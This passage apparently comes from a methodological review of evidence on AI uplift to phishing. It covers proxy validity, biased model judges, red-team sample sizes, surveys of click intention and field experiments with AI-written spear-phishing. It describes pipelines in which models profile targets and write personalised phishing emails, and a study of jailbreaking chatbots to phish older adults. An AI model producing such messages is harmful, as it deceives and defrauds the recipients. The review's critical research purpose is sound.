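A reasonably good proxy can therefore look poor only because the experiments were small. Subtracting the known error variances before calculating R² corrects for this. In simulations with 200 past changes, a true R² of 0.5, and as much noise as real variation, the uncorrected estimate averaged 0.13 and the corrected one averaged 0.53. A single corrected estimate was still typically off by about 0.17.

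Noise can also make a proxy look better than it is. The correction assumes that errors in the score and the outcome are unrelated, which is doubtful if both come from the same people. With a correlation of 0.3 between the errors, the corrected estimate averaged 0.86 when the true R² was 0.6. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which is based on a workshop with 26 experts from online platforms and universities, describes an extreme case in which analysts reshuffle users between groups at random. There are no real effects, but the apparent effects on two related metrics are still correlated. Phishing studies that record clicks and passwords from the same recipients have this problem.

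Even with a true R² of 0.6, the company can decide on few changes from the score alone. Suppose it accepts at most a 10% chance that a change it releases fails to help users. In the support example, the surrogate threshold effect is then a gain of 2.94 points in the score. Only 14% of changes gain that much, and another 6% score badly enough to reject without a test. The company needs to A/B test the remaining 80%.

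### A judge that favours one side

Adding tasks reduces random error but not a judge's bias. Suppose the old version of the support agent answers 63% of tasks well and the new version 65%, and the judge passes 90% of good answers and 5% of bad ones. The pass rates are then 58.55% and 60.25%, so the measured gain is 1.7 points instead of 2. This is harmless if the judge shrinks the effect of every change by the same factor, because R² then stays the same.

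Suppose the new version writes in a style that the judge likes less, and the judge passes only 87% of its good answers. The new version's pass rate falls to 58.3%, so a real gain of 2 points looks like a loss of 0.25 points. Running more tasks would make the company more certain of the wrong answer. Schultzberg points to one documented cause of such bias, which is that language models tend to prefer their own writing. Human ratings of answers from both versions can reveal the bias.

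Uplift studies seem particularly vulnerable to this. Plans written with AI probably differ from plans written without it in style as well as substance, so a model grader that gives fluent text higher scores will find uplift where there is none.

### When the score makes the decision

Once a company starts releasing changes based on a high score alone, it runs A/B tests only on changes with middling scores. It then stops collecting the data that would show whether the score still predicts outcomes. Schultzberg shows that the data from the remaining tests are compatible with any failure rate, from 0% to 100%, among the changes released without a test.

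Teams may learn to raise the score without helping users. Schultzberg simulated a product where large gains in the score stop benefiting users. The share of released changes that failed to help users rose to 31%, above the promised limit of 10%. Monitoring only the remaining A/B tests detected the problem in 1.7% of runs. Adding tests of a random 40% of released changes raised detection to 96%.

### The Upworthy test

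Schultzberg also tried the method on real data from Upworthy, a media site that tested different headlines for the same article on its readers. The public archive contains 32,487 of these experiments. Schultzberg started with the 4,873 set aside for exploratory work, removed those from a period of faulty randomisation and those with too few views, and kept one pair of headlines from each of 183 experiments.

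GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated every headline from 0 to 100, five times over, for how clearly it told readers what they would get. The outcome was the share of viewers who clicked. (Here clicks are the target, not a proxy.)

The reliabilities were high, at 0.93 for the ratings and 0.74 for the clicks, but the corrected R² was only 0.023. The fitted threshold for choosing a headline without a test was a gain of 134 points. The largest possible gain is 100, so every headline had to be A/B tested. Schultzberg also analyzed ten kinds of headline change separately, with 9 to 27 examples of each. R² was at most 0.15, and none of the associations was clearly different from zero.

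A fairly obvious explanation is that the judge rated clarity, while people often click on a headline because it leaves something out. A judge told to predict clicks might have done better. The test is good evidence that measuring a score precisely does not make it predictive, but weak evidence about AI judges in general.

Results elsewhere are mixed. *A/B Agent* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.742 (an R² of 0.55) between a model's ratings of how correct proposed business strategies were and their results in A/B tests. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), which reports mostly negative results from a pre-registered set of experiments, explains how easily such figures can mislead. Published collections of A/B tests mostly contain tests that the new design won, so a judge that always picks the new design is right about 75–85% of the time. In Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B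 Tests?*, language models' predictions of how people would respond made treatments appear less than half as effective as they really were.

### From products to misuse

All of these results come from product data, where nobody was trying to hurt anyone. The mathematics also applies to misuse, because noise and biased judges distort any proxy in the same way, but the R² of 0.023 is specific to one rating of headlines.

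To run the same test on a misuse proxy, researchers would need studies that measured AI's effect on both the proxy and the harm. Sigerson and colleagues report that large platforms run 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, and that many platforms still have too few long-running ones to learn a good surrogate. Misuse researchers have almost no experiments with losses as the outcome.

As with drugs, the past studies would also have to be of the same class as the new case. Most workshop participants thought the same of product experiments, where a surrogate learned from changes to notifications could be very misleading for changes to a ranking algorithm. Combining classes can even create an association that neither class has on its own. Schultzberg constructs two classes that each have an R² of zero, but a combined R² of 0.81 because one has higher average effects on both score and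 outcome. Something similar could happen if researchers combined bulk spam with targeted fraud. AI might increase both replies and losses more in targeted fraud, even if the effect on replies did not predict the effect on losses within either type.

Finally, the relationship between evaluation scores and outcomes would have to hold even as people react to the AI. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) shows that a benchmark comparison alone cannot predict the result of an A/B test if users change their prompts to suit the model. Criminals have at least as much reason to adapt as ordinary users, and defenders adapt too.

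The platforms' experience is encouraging in one respect, because Sigerson and colleagues found broad agreement that short-term and long-term effects rarely have opposite signs. In an analysis they cite of 200 Netflix tests, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of cases. But the platforms' early measure is often just a short-term version of the target, such as a week of activity as a proxy for six months of it. The equivalent for misuse would be to count a week of thefts rather than a week of clicks. Clickbait is also a known exception to the pattern of matching signs. When Facebook weakened its quality filters, including the one for clickbait, for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years.

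### The surrogate index

A single early measure may miss much of what a treatment does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several into one forecast. They take older records that contain both the early measures and the late outcome, and estimate the average late outcome for people with given early measures and background characteristics. They then apply this formula to everyone in a new experiment and compare the average forecast in the treatment and control groups. In the simplest linear case,

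predicted effect on the target = γ₁ × (effect on measure 1) + γ₂ × (effect on measure 2) + …

where each γ is the weight of that measure in the older records.

A test of the index used data from a job-training programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California, which had randomly assigned 5,445 people. Over nine years the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points. The index combined employment, earnings and welfare receipt over the first six quarters, using weights from three other places, and predicted 6.1 points. Assuming that the average effect over those six quarters would continue gave an estimate of 11.7 points. With only one quarter of data, the index predicted 1.1 points.

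The index works only if the early measures together satisfy the Prentice criterion among people with the same background characteristics. It also requires comparability, meaning that the early measures predict the late outcome the same way in the older records and the new experiment. Neither assumption can be tested with those two data sets alone. Athey and colleagues could check because they had all nine years of data, and the Prentice criterion failed when they used three or fewer quarters of early measures.

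In the invented phishing funnel from the first section, suppose AI attracts 400 more clicks from people who are only curious. An index based on clicks alone would wrongly predict two more losses, while an index that includes passwords could correctly predict no increase. But if AI also helps the criminal exploit the stolen passwords, even the second forecast would be too low, because neither clicks nor passwords capture that effect. Forecasts would be too high if they relied on records from before most accounts required a second login code, because those records would violate comparability.

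Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026) add in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* that confounding between the early measures and the outcome generally biases weights estimated in this way. For instance, careless people may click more and also protect their bank accounts less. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora, a music service, where forecasts from non-experimental data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

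### Why counting rare harms is no way out

Researchers could avoid many of these assumptions by observing the target outcome in some cases. In *Predictions as Surrogates*, Ji, Lei and Zrnic (2026) use a random subset of cases with known outcomes to correct a much larger number of AI predictions. If the harm is rare, however, the subset may contain no instances of it.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how large a test has to be before finding no harm means much. Suppose that evaluators send a model a series of independent prompts and get no harmful output. They want to know whether its harm rate is unacceptably high or acceptably low. The number of prompts they need is

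n ≈ −ln τ / (p(1 − r))

- n is the number of independent prompts, none of which produces harm.
- p is the unacceptable harm rate, as a share of prompts.
- r is the acceptable rate divided by p, so r = 0.5 means that half the unacceptable rate would be acceptable.
- τ is the factor by which the result should multiply the odds that the rate is unacceptable, so τ = 0.1 means cutting those odds to a tenth.

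For a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, with r = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, n is 2.303 / 0.00005, or about 46,000 prompts. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. Many suites also contain groups of similar prompts, which provide less information than independent ones. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, evaluators would need about 1.9 times as many prompts.

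Comparing two models is harder still. Kaur calculates that even when one model's harm rate is 1%, it takes about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that the other's rate is half as high.

These figures are for harmful outputs, which are a proxy for actual harm and far more common. With the same r and τ, an event as rare as the pharmacy "conversions" in the Storm spam campaign (one in 12.5 million emails) would require about 58 million emails with no successes.

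Kaur proposes a more discriminating test instead of a larger one. Suppose a skilled team trying to break a model's safeguards would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attempt would then cut the odds that the model is dangerous to a ninth of their previous value. Achieving the same reduction with ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 of them at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. But to estimate the team's success rates, evaluators need models they already know to be dangerous or safe.

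## Surveys that ask people what they would do

Surveys use people like those a criminal might target, rather than a model, to judge messages. Researchers show participants a deceptive message and ask how convincing it is and what they would do if they received it. These surveys are cheap and harm nobody.

### Four levels of personal detail

For *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) recruited 180 working adults in the United States. Participants gave their name, employer, job title and responsibilities, the first name of a coworker, and a project the two of them shared. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, used these details to write phishing emails at four levels of personalisation.

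Each participant saw two emails from each level in random order and rated how convincing each one was from 0 to 100. They also chose whether to open the link, investigate further, delete the email or report it as phishing. The survey produced 1,436 usable responses.

| Level | What the model knew | Average rating | Chose to open the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Employer | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| 2 | Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
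| 3 | Also responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| 4 | Also coworker and shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

Level 4 emails scored 7.6 points higher than Level 1 emails (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 11.1), and participants were more willing to open them. The smaller differences in willingness between Level 1 and the two middle levels could be due to chance. The share of emails that participants said they would open was 1.35 times as high at Level 4 as at Level 1. The odds ratio was 2.29, but this describes the change in odds for a given participant and does not mean that the share more than doubled.

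The survey also measured how often participants chose to report the email, which a click count would miss. Among participants who chose not to open the link, the reporting rate was 37% at Level 1 and 28% at Level 4. Participants also opened the link in more of the Level 4 emails, so the share of all emails they reported fell from about 25% to 16%. An employer who receives a report can warn other staff, so personalisation might also increase harm by making people who don't click less likely to report the email.

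These results do not measure uplift from AI, because GPT-4o wrote every email and there were no human-written emails for comparison. Data collection ended in May 2025, so current models may write more convincing emails.

### What participants gain and lose by knowing

Participants knew that the emails were simulated and that an AI had written them. A field experiment with the same emails would have required sending deceptive messages to real workplaces and using the names of real colleagues. The survey avoided this and let the researchers show each person all four levels.

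Repeated comparisons make a study much more precise. If each of the 180 participants had rated only one email, the margin of error on the difference between Levels 1 and 4 would have been about 12 points either way, too wide to detect a difference of 7.6 points. Because each participant rated eight emails, the margin was 3.5 points.

Participants could also explain their choices. Two thirds of the 329 comments on personal details were in the email's favour, and the rest were against it. One participant rejected an email that mentioned lesson plans, explaining, "I don't do lesson plans". Nearly all the comments on the use of email (58 of 62) were negative, often because participants expected a real request to come through Microsoft Teams or by phone.

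The explanations suggest that how well details fit matters more than how many there are. In 300 of the 358 Level 4 emails, a named sender mentioned the participant's coworker, and participants chose to open 47.3% of these. The published percentages imply that they chose to open only about 21% of the other 58, which is below the Level 1 figure. The model selected the senders, so this comparison is not randomised, but it gives researchers a specific hypothesis to test.

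The disadvantage is that the participants had just answered questions about phishing and saw only fake messages, so they were not deciding whether to trust an email. They also could not ignore an email, or investigate it and then click. Francia and colleagues therefore call the choice to open a link "click intention" and do not use it to estimate how many people would click in a real inbox.

### The earlier text-message study

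Many of the same researchers at Brigham Young University had already compared AI with human writers. In *Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2024) gave each of 25 people 12 printed text messages based on their job, hobbies or social media posts. GPT-4 had written six and cybersecurity students the other six. Participants ranked the messages from most to least convincing and marked the point above which they would click.

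Participants said they would click on 28.0% of GPT-4's messages and 21.3% of the students'. The difference was not statistically significant, and the average ranks were almost identical (6.41 and 6.58, where 1 is the most convincing). The topic mattered more than who wrote the message. Participants said they would click on 38% of messages about their job, 19% of those about hobbies and 17% of those about social media posts.

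A journal version followed in 2026. According to Paubox's *Study finds some staff cannot spot AI written phishing messages*, it reports a confidence interval for the 6.7-point difference that runs from 2.9 points in the students' favour to 16.3 points in GPT-4's, and estimates that detecting a difference of that size would take about 100 participants. KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds* appears to be about this study, but its headline presents an uncertain difference in stated choices as an increase in successful scams.

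The 2024 paper expresses more confidence in differences between messages than in the percentages themselves. This is reasonable if the artificial setting affects all messages equally, but it may not have done so here. Most students (71%) wrote a placeholder instead of a web address, which the researchers replaced with a shortened link, while GPT-4 usually invented a full address. Ten of the 25 participants said that shortened links made them suspicious, so part of GPT-4's advantage may have come from the links. On the other hand, GPT-4 put emojis in 66% of its messages and the students in only 2%, and all six participants who discussed emojis as a matter of style said that emojis made a message less credible.

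The survey setting could also favour some kinds of message over others. Of the eight participants who mentioned urgent wording, six said it made them less likely to click. People sorting printed messages have time to recognise pressure as a warning sign, but someone hurrying between meetings may not. A survey could therefore rank an urgent message below a calm one even if the urgent message gets more clicks in practice.

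### From intention to behaviour

Psychologists have long studied whether people do what they say they intend to do. The most useful evidence comes from experiments that change people's intentions and then check whether their behaviour changes too. Webb and Sheeran (2006) collected 47 such experiments in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* In *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change*, Conner and Norman (2025) compare the results with two later syntheses, Rhodes and Dickau (2012) on physical activity and McDermott and colleagues (2016) on physical activity and healthy eating.

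The effect sizes below are differences between the treatment and control groups in standard deviations.

| Synthesis | Experiments | Effect on intention | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and Sheeran | 47 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Rhodes and Dickau | 11 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| McDermott and colleagues | 25 | 0.64 | 0.41 |

An effect of 0.66 puts the average person in the treatment group above about 75% of the control group, and an effect of 0.36 puts them above about 64%. Across the three syntheses, behaviour changed between one third and two thirds as much as intention. Some of this gap may be an artefact, because Webb and Sheeran selected experiments in which intentions had changed significantly, which favours experiments where chance exaggerated that change.

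Experiments that changed intentions more also tended to change behaviour more. The correlation across experiments was 0.57 (R² = 0.32) in Webb and Sheeran's synthesis and 0.50 (R² = 0.25) in Rhodes and Dickau's. Both correlations are far below IQWiG's threshold of 0.85 for medical surrogates.

Behaviour can also change when intentions do not. In 15 further experiments that Webb and Sheeran examined, the average effect was 0.07 on intention and 0.20 on behaviour. In the terms used for medical surrogates, the line relating the two effects has an intercept above zero. Similarly, more people might click on a phishing email if it reached them at a busier time of day, even though people surveyed would find it no more convincing.

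Applying the ratio of 0.36 to 0.66 to a phishing survey would be a mistake because people who intend to exercise sometimes fail to follow through, whereas phishing victims open a malicious link without intending to, having misjudged what it is. Intentions also predict behaviour better when they are stable. Conner and Norman cite a study in which the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 for people with more stable intentions and 0.27 for people with less stable ones. Quick answers about an imaginary email probably reflect less stable intentions.

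### Laboratory ratings and real inboxes

A more direct test compares laboratory ratings with what people do when a simulated phishing email arrives without warning. For *The Phishing Email Suspicion Test (PEST)*, Hakim, Ebner and colleagues (2020) asked 97 undergraduates to rate emails from 1 ("definitely safe") to 4 ("definitely suspicious"). The emails included 84 simulated phishing messages from an earlier field experiment, in which each had gone to about 40 unsuspecting people.

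Emails that seemed less suspicious in the laboratory had attracted more clicks in the field, but the rank correlation was only −0.22 (P = 0.048). (A caption in the paper reverses the direction.) Given two of these emails, the one with the lower suspicion score would have more clicks roughly 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a guess.

The true relationship is probably stronger, because 40 recipients are too few to measure an email's click rate well. Of the 84 emails, 40 got no clicks. We would expect about that many if the true click rates averaged 3% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The reliability of the measured rates would then be 0.55. Dividing the correlation by the square root of 0.55 gives −0.30, and at that correlation we would win the bet about 60% of the time. Sending each email to 400 people would raise the reliability to about 0.92.

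Pehlivanoglu, Shoenfelt and colleagues (2024), in *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype*, tested the same people in both settings. They sent 60 simulated phishing emails over 30 days to 182 adults aged 18 to 90, who did not know the emails were part of the study. The participants later took a laboratory test with 20 phishing emails and 20 safe ones. Their laboratory score was

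d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of phishing emails they called suspicious, F is the share of safe emails they called suspicious, and z converts each share to a position on the normal curve. People who call everything suspicious get a score of zero, because H and F are equal.

People who were better at telling the emails apart were less susceptible in the field. The correlation was −0.21, so the laboratory score accounted for about 4% of the variation in susceptibility there. The field measure was crude, which may have weakened the correlation. It gave one point each for opening an email, clicking a link and submitting information at least once in the month, so a person who clicked once scored the same as one who clicked 20 times.

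This individual-level association bears on whether a test can identify vulnerable people. To compare AI-written messages with human-written ones, we need to know whether ratings predict which messages get more clicks, as in the study by Hakim and colleagues. Both studies also measured suspicion rather than asking people what they would do, so they are only indirect evidence about what people say they would click.

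### Ranking messages and sizing effects

Ratings can rank messages when the differences between them are large. NIST, the US standards agency, publishes a user guide (2023) for the Phish Scale, a method for rating how hard it is to recognise an email as phishing. In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) used the scale in a study of 12,511 employees at a financial technology firm. The click rate was 7.0% for emails rated easy to recognise and 15.0% for those rated hard. The scale is a structured method, and untrained survey participants might not rate emails as well without it. When the differences between messages are small, the weak correlation in Hakim and colleagues' study suggests that survey rankings are not much better than guesses.

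The surveys are much worse at predicting the size of an effect than its direction. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) found, as the workplace survey did, that personalisation makes phishing more effective. Phishing Tackle, a security company, gives the study's click rates as 3.7% for generic AI-written emails and 10.0% for automatically personalised ones. The workplace survey's figures were 31.9% and 43.0%, which overstated both rates and the difference between them but understated the ratio (1.35 instead of 2.7).

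Scaling the survey results down does not solve the problem. If we divide both survey figures by 8.6, the lower one matches the observed rate for generic emails, but the higher one becomes 5.0%, half the observed rate for personalised emails. We shouldn't expect an exact match, because the two studies used different people and different emails, and even the survey's Level 1 emails named the recipient's employer. But until researchers test the same messages both in a survey and by sending them to people, we have no sound basis for choosing a conversion factor.

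## Field experiments that count clicks

In a field experiment, researchers send simulated phishing emails to real inboxes, with a different link for each recipient, and record who opens theirs. The links lead to a harmless page, usually one that explains the study. Unlike surveys, these experiments measure what people actually do.

### An experiment with 101 volunteers

The most widely quoted click rates for AI phishing come from *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026). Spear phishing is phishing tailored to a particular person. The researchers recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities, offering a $5 gift card or donation. Participants gave their affiliation and field of work and agreed to receive what the researchers called targeted marketing emails. The researchers did not mention phishing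 or say that they would record clicks.

The researchers randomly assigned the participants to four groups. Everyone in the control group received the same email, adapted from real spam, which offered a place at a research workshop for a fee. The second group received an email that the researchers wrote using established persuasion techniques. It appeared to come from a prominent academic, invited the recipient to join a cross-disciplinary project, and was the same for the whole group apart from the recipient's name. For the third group, an AI tool searched the web for information about each participant, compiled a profile and wrote a personal email. The same tool wrote the fourth group's emails, but the researchers checked each one and corrected some.

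GPT-4o did the searching, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the emails. Both models date from 2024 and are several generations old, so current models may do better.

| Group | Participants who clicked | Click rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (adapted spam) | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4–29% |
| Human expert | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35–72% |
| AI | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35–71% |
| AI with human checks | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37–73% |

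(The counts are those implied by the published percentages, and the intervals are calculated from them.)

The AI emails clearly did better than the adapted spam, but the size of the advantage is very uncertain. Their click rate was 42 percentage points higher (95% interval 17 to 61), or 4.7 times as high (95% interval 1.5 to 14). The interval for the ratio is wide because the adapted spam got only three clicks.

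Heiding and colleagues describe the AI emails as "on par" with the human expert's. The two click rates are almost identical, but the interval for the difference extends about 26 percentage points in each direction, so an experiment of this size could easily miss a substantial advantage for either side. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a large effect, which suits the comparison with spam but can't show that the AI and expert emails are equally effective.

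A formatting mistake makes the tie even less certain. In 11 of the 24 human expert emails, the link covered the rest of the message instead of a few words. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with 5 of the 13 (38%) who received the email as intended. The mistake may have made the link easier to notice, or the difference may be chance.

### What the control emails were

The size of the effect depends heavily on the choice of control. Email clients sometimes blocked the original spam, so the researchers reworded it until every client they tested accepted it. The reworded email was generic and not designed to be especially persuasive, although its mention of a research workshop suited a university audience. The researchers had expected fewer than 5% of recipients to click.

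The 42-point gap is therefore the gain from replacing mass-produced spam with a carefully designed email, and the human expert's email achieved the same gain without AI. AI could greatly increase clicks for a criminal who would otherwise send spam, but the best estimate of the increase is zero for one who already writes good phishing emails. That criminal would still save time, since the researchers needed about 34 minutes per target by hand and under three minutes with the AI tool.

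The comparison also leaves out the effect of spam filters. No filter blocked an AI-written email, while the researchers dropped control texts that filters caught. In real use, AI might therefore have an additional advantage over ordinary spam.

Participants had also signed up for, and received, emails relevant to their field. People who have agreed to take part in a study of marketing emails have less reason to be suspicious than people who receive the same message unexpectedly, so the 54% click rate is unlikely to carry over to ordinary inboxes.

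*Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024) reports an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers. According to a summary by Czybik and colleagues, click rates among its 112 participants reached 44% for emails written by GPT-4 and 79% for emails that people wrote using psychological techniques. The gap closed between the two experiments mainly because the human rate fell by 25 points, which better models can't explain. The AI rate rose by only 10 points. The two experiments used different participants and different emails, which could account for much of the change.

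Heiding and colleagues' own ratings of the AI emails are more direct evidence of progress, although they reflect the researchers' judgement of quality rather than clicks. The researchers would have left 71% of the newer emails unchanged, compared with 25% of those from 2023.

### How the 54% figure spread

The annual *Digital Defense Report* (Microsoft, 2025), published in October, draws heavily on the company's own monitoring, including the 5 billion emails it screens each day. A summary from Microsoft gives a click rate of 54% for AI-automated phishing, compared with 12% for "standard attempts". These rates appear next to a figure from the company's monitoring of billions of attempts to create accounts, so readers could easily assume that Microsoft had observed the click rates in real attacks too.

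The figures almost certainly come from the 101 volunteers. SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* attributes a third figure to the Microsoft report, that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. All three match those of Heiding and colleagues, whose journal article appeared in February 2026, though an earlier version had been public since late 2024. The common origin is inferred from this match, since no citation has been confirmed.

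The description of the comparison changed as the figures spread. A control group of 26 volunteers who received one adapted spam text became "standard attempts". PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often* then called them "human ones" in its headline. This contradicts the experiment, in which emails written by a human expert had the same click rate as the AI emails. SC Media wrote that AI emails are 4.5 times more likely to "fool" recipients, but the experiment recorded only whether recipients opened a link.

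The profit figure is based even less directly on observation. To model it, Heiding and colleagues had to assume how often a click earns the criminal money, and they took those rates from legitimate marketing because they found no credible estimates for phishing.

### An experiment on a whole university

Czybik and colleagues tested personalised phishing on a much larger group, 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. The employees hadn't volunteered, because the experiment was part of the university's mandatory phishing training. A week before the first emails went out, everyone received a message announcing the training and telling them to delete suspicious emails without clicking. The researchers had the university's spam filter let through emails from their server.

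They compared four kinds of email:

- **AI-personalised:** Small language models running on the researchers' own hardware searched for public information about each person and wrote an individual message, such as an invitation to a conference.
- **Human-personalised:** A senior security researcher spent five minutes reading about each target and two minutes writing to them.
- **AI generic:** GPT-4o wrote one invitation to a staff survey, which went to everyone in the group.
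- **Human generic:** The researchers adapted a password-reset email from the university's earlier training.

| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate (of delivered) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-personalised | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Human-personalised | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| AI generic | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Human generic | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues state that they measure initial engagement, although the attacks they imitate may aim to steal passwords or install malware. Their main result is that personalisation with language models nearly tripled the click rate.

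### Reworking the headline ratio

The published ratio of 2.74 is the click rate for all personalised emails (354 of 3,276 delivered) divided by the rate for all generic ones (144 of 3,653). The personalised emails include some personalised by humans, so the ratio isn't purely an effect of AI. Removing those emails reduces it only slightly, to 2.6.

A more serious problem is that the personalised and generic emails went to different kinds of people. The researchers could personalise an email only if they found public information about the recipient, which they did for 4,010 employees. The other 3,731 received generic emails and made up most of the generic groups. Employees with public information clicked on 5.9% of the generic emails delivered to them, compared with 3.6% for the others, some of whom may have had inactive accounts or rarely read their university email. The headline ratio therefore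 includes this difference between recipients as well as any effect of personalisation.

Fortunately, the researchers had randomly set aside 600 people with public information to receive generic emails, and the appendix gives their results separately. Comparing only people with public information removes the problem:

| Email | Clicked, of delivered | Click rate | AI-personalised rate as a multiple of this one (95% interval) |
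|---|---|---|---|
| AI-personalised | 330 of 3,177 | 10.4% | |
| AI generic | 18 of 264 | 6.8% | 1.5 (0.96–2.4) |
| Human generic | 14 of 283 | 4.9% | 2.1 (1.2–3.5) |

Personalisation still appears to help, but by considerably less than in the headline result. The intervals are wide because the two comparison groups had only 32 clicks between them. If six more people had clicked on the generic AI email, the ratio would have been 1.1 instead of 1.5.

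Click rates also depend on whether clicks are divided by emails sent or emails delivered. The paper mostly uses emails delivered, but its 10.0% rate for AI-personalised emails is 330 clicks divided by the 3,310 emails sent. The appendix likewise uses emails sent for the comparison groups as a whole, giving 6.0% and 4.7%, but uses emails delivered for their subgroups.

Either base is defensible if researchers use it throughout. Delivered emails are the natural base for studying how people react to a message. But among people with public information, 96% of the AI-personalised emails arrived, compared with 88% of the generic AI emails and 94% of the generic human ones, so dropping undelivered emails could make the groups no longer comparable. Using emails sent preserves the randomised groups and gives ratios of 1.7 and 2.1. With the same number of clicks, the P value for the comparison with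 generic AI emails then falls from 0.06 to 0.03, below the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The workplace survey's ratio of 1.35 is well within the reworked ratio's interval of 0.96 to 2.4. It had looked far too low next to the published ratio of 2.7, which is outside that interval.

### What else differed between the emails

Even the reworked ratios don't isolate the effect of personalisation, because the emails also used different lures. The personalised messages were mostly invitations and offers of collaboration, while the generic ones were a staff survey and a password reset. Staff may have learned to recognise the password reset, because it closely resembled emails from earlier training. An experiment on personalisation alone would have sent everyone a conference invitation and varied only how well it fitted the recipient.

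The AI emails also came from different models. GPT-4o wrote the generic one, but a much smaller model, a version of Phi-4 with 14 billion parameters, wrote the personalised ones. A stronger model might have made personalisation more effective.

Surprisingly, personalisation raised click rates mainly among people with less public information. Among people with short or medium-length profiles, 12.4% clicked on AI-personalised emails and 6.0% on generic ones. Among those with the longest profiles, the rates were 6.3% and 5.5%. Czybik and colleagues found that the models reused less of the profile when it was longer, and the emails drifted away from the person's interests.

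Czybik and colleagues regard their click rates as a lower bound because they warned participants in advance and used small models. This is plausible for the rates, but the ratios may not be lower bounds. If the warning mainly made people suspicious of familiar scams, it would have reduced clicks on the password reset more than clicks on an unusual personal invitation, and so increased the ratio.

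Letting the emails past the spam filter seems to have mattered less, because the university's commercial filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 when the researchers ran their emails through it. A real campaign could still fare worse if filters learned to recognise repeat senders.

### Why human writers won in one experiment and tied in the other

In Braunschweig, the human-personalised emails had 2.3 times the click rate of the AI-personalised ones. The researchers chose the 100 recipients at random from people with public information, so differences between recipients are unlikely to explain the gap. The 95% interval for the human rate is 17–34%, well above the AI rate of 10.4%.

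In the experiment with 101 volunteers, human and AI emails tied. One likely reason is that the AI was better than the small models Czybik and colleagues used to keep personal data on their own machines. Heiding and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the strongest models available in 2024, and judged that their tool had found correct and sufficient information in 88% of cases. When Czybik and colleagues tried ChatGPT on a few consenting people, it produced better profiles than their small models had.

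The human emails also differed between the studies. The Braunschweig researcher wrote to each person individually, using the same information as the AI, whereas Heiding and colleagues sent a single human-written email to a whole group. Their AI therefore had an advantage in personalisation, so we can't infer from the tie which would win if both were personalised.

The results may not conflict. The human advantage in Braunschweig was 14 percentage points, and the smaller experiment could not rule out one as large as 26 points. Neither experiment supports a general ranking of people and AI as phishing writers, because Braunschweig had one human writer and Heiding and colleagues used one human-written text.

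### A test on older adults

For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) worked with Reuters journalists to send AI-written phishing emails to 108 volunteers from a retirement community and a computer club for older people in California. Each volunteer received one to three emails, and 12 people clicked.

That is 11% of the people (95% interval 6–18%) but only 4.5% of the 268 emails. Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* gives the 11% shortly before a figure from the security company Proofpoint, whose clients' employees fell for 5.8% of simulated phishing emails. The 11% is a share of people, so it can't be compared directly with Proofpoint's share of emails. Per email, the older volunteers clicked slightly less often than the employees, although the two groups and their emails were too different for a fair comparison.

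The Reuters test had no human-written emails, so it can't show uplift. The journalists also generated several dozen emails and picked the nine that seemed most likely to work, as a criminal might, so the result reflects both AI writing and human selection. Emails from Meta's chatbot drew 8 of the 12 clicks, but Reuters cautions that the study was not designed to compare chatbots.

Heiding and Lermen call the 12 people "compromised", which is too strong. The link took them straight to a page explaining the study, and nobody asked them for a password or money. The volunteers knew they were in a study of emails and received several messages within days, which Heiding and Lermen think may have made them more cautious than usual.

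### A vendor's series

Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training, has compared AI with its own human writers three times since 2023. Hoxhunt's *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (2025) reports the share of users who clicked:

| Date | AI | Human | AI relative to human |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 2.9% | 4.2% | 31% lower |
| November 2024 | 2.1% | 2.3% | about 10% lower |
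| March 2025 | 2.78% | 2.25% | 24% higher |

Hoxhunt summarises this as a 55% improvement in AI's performance relative to humans. But the click rate on AI-written emails was slightly lower in 2025 than in 2023, so the whole reversal comes from the rate on human-written emails falling by almost half. Hoxhunt's users may have become better at spotting the kinds of email its staff write, in which case the series partly measures the success of its training.

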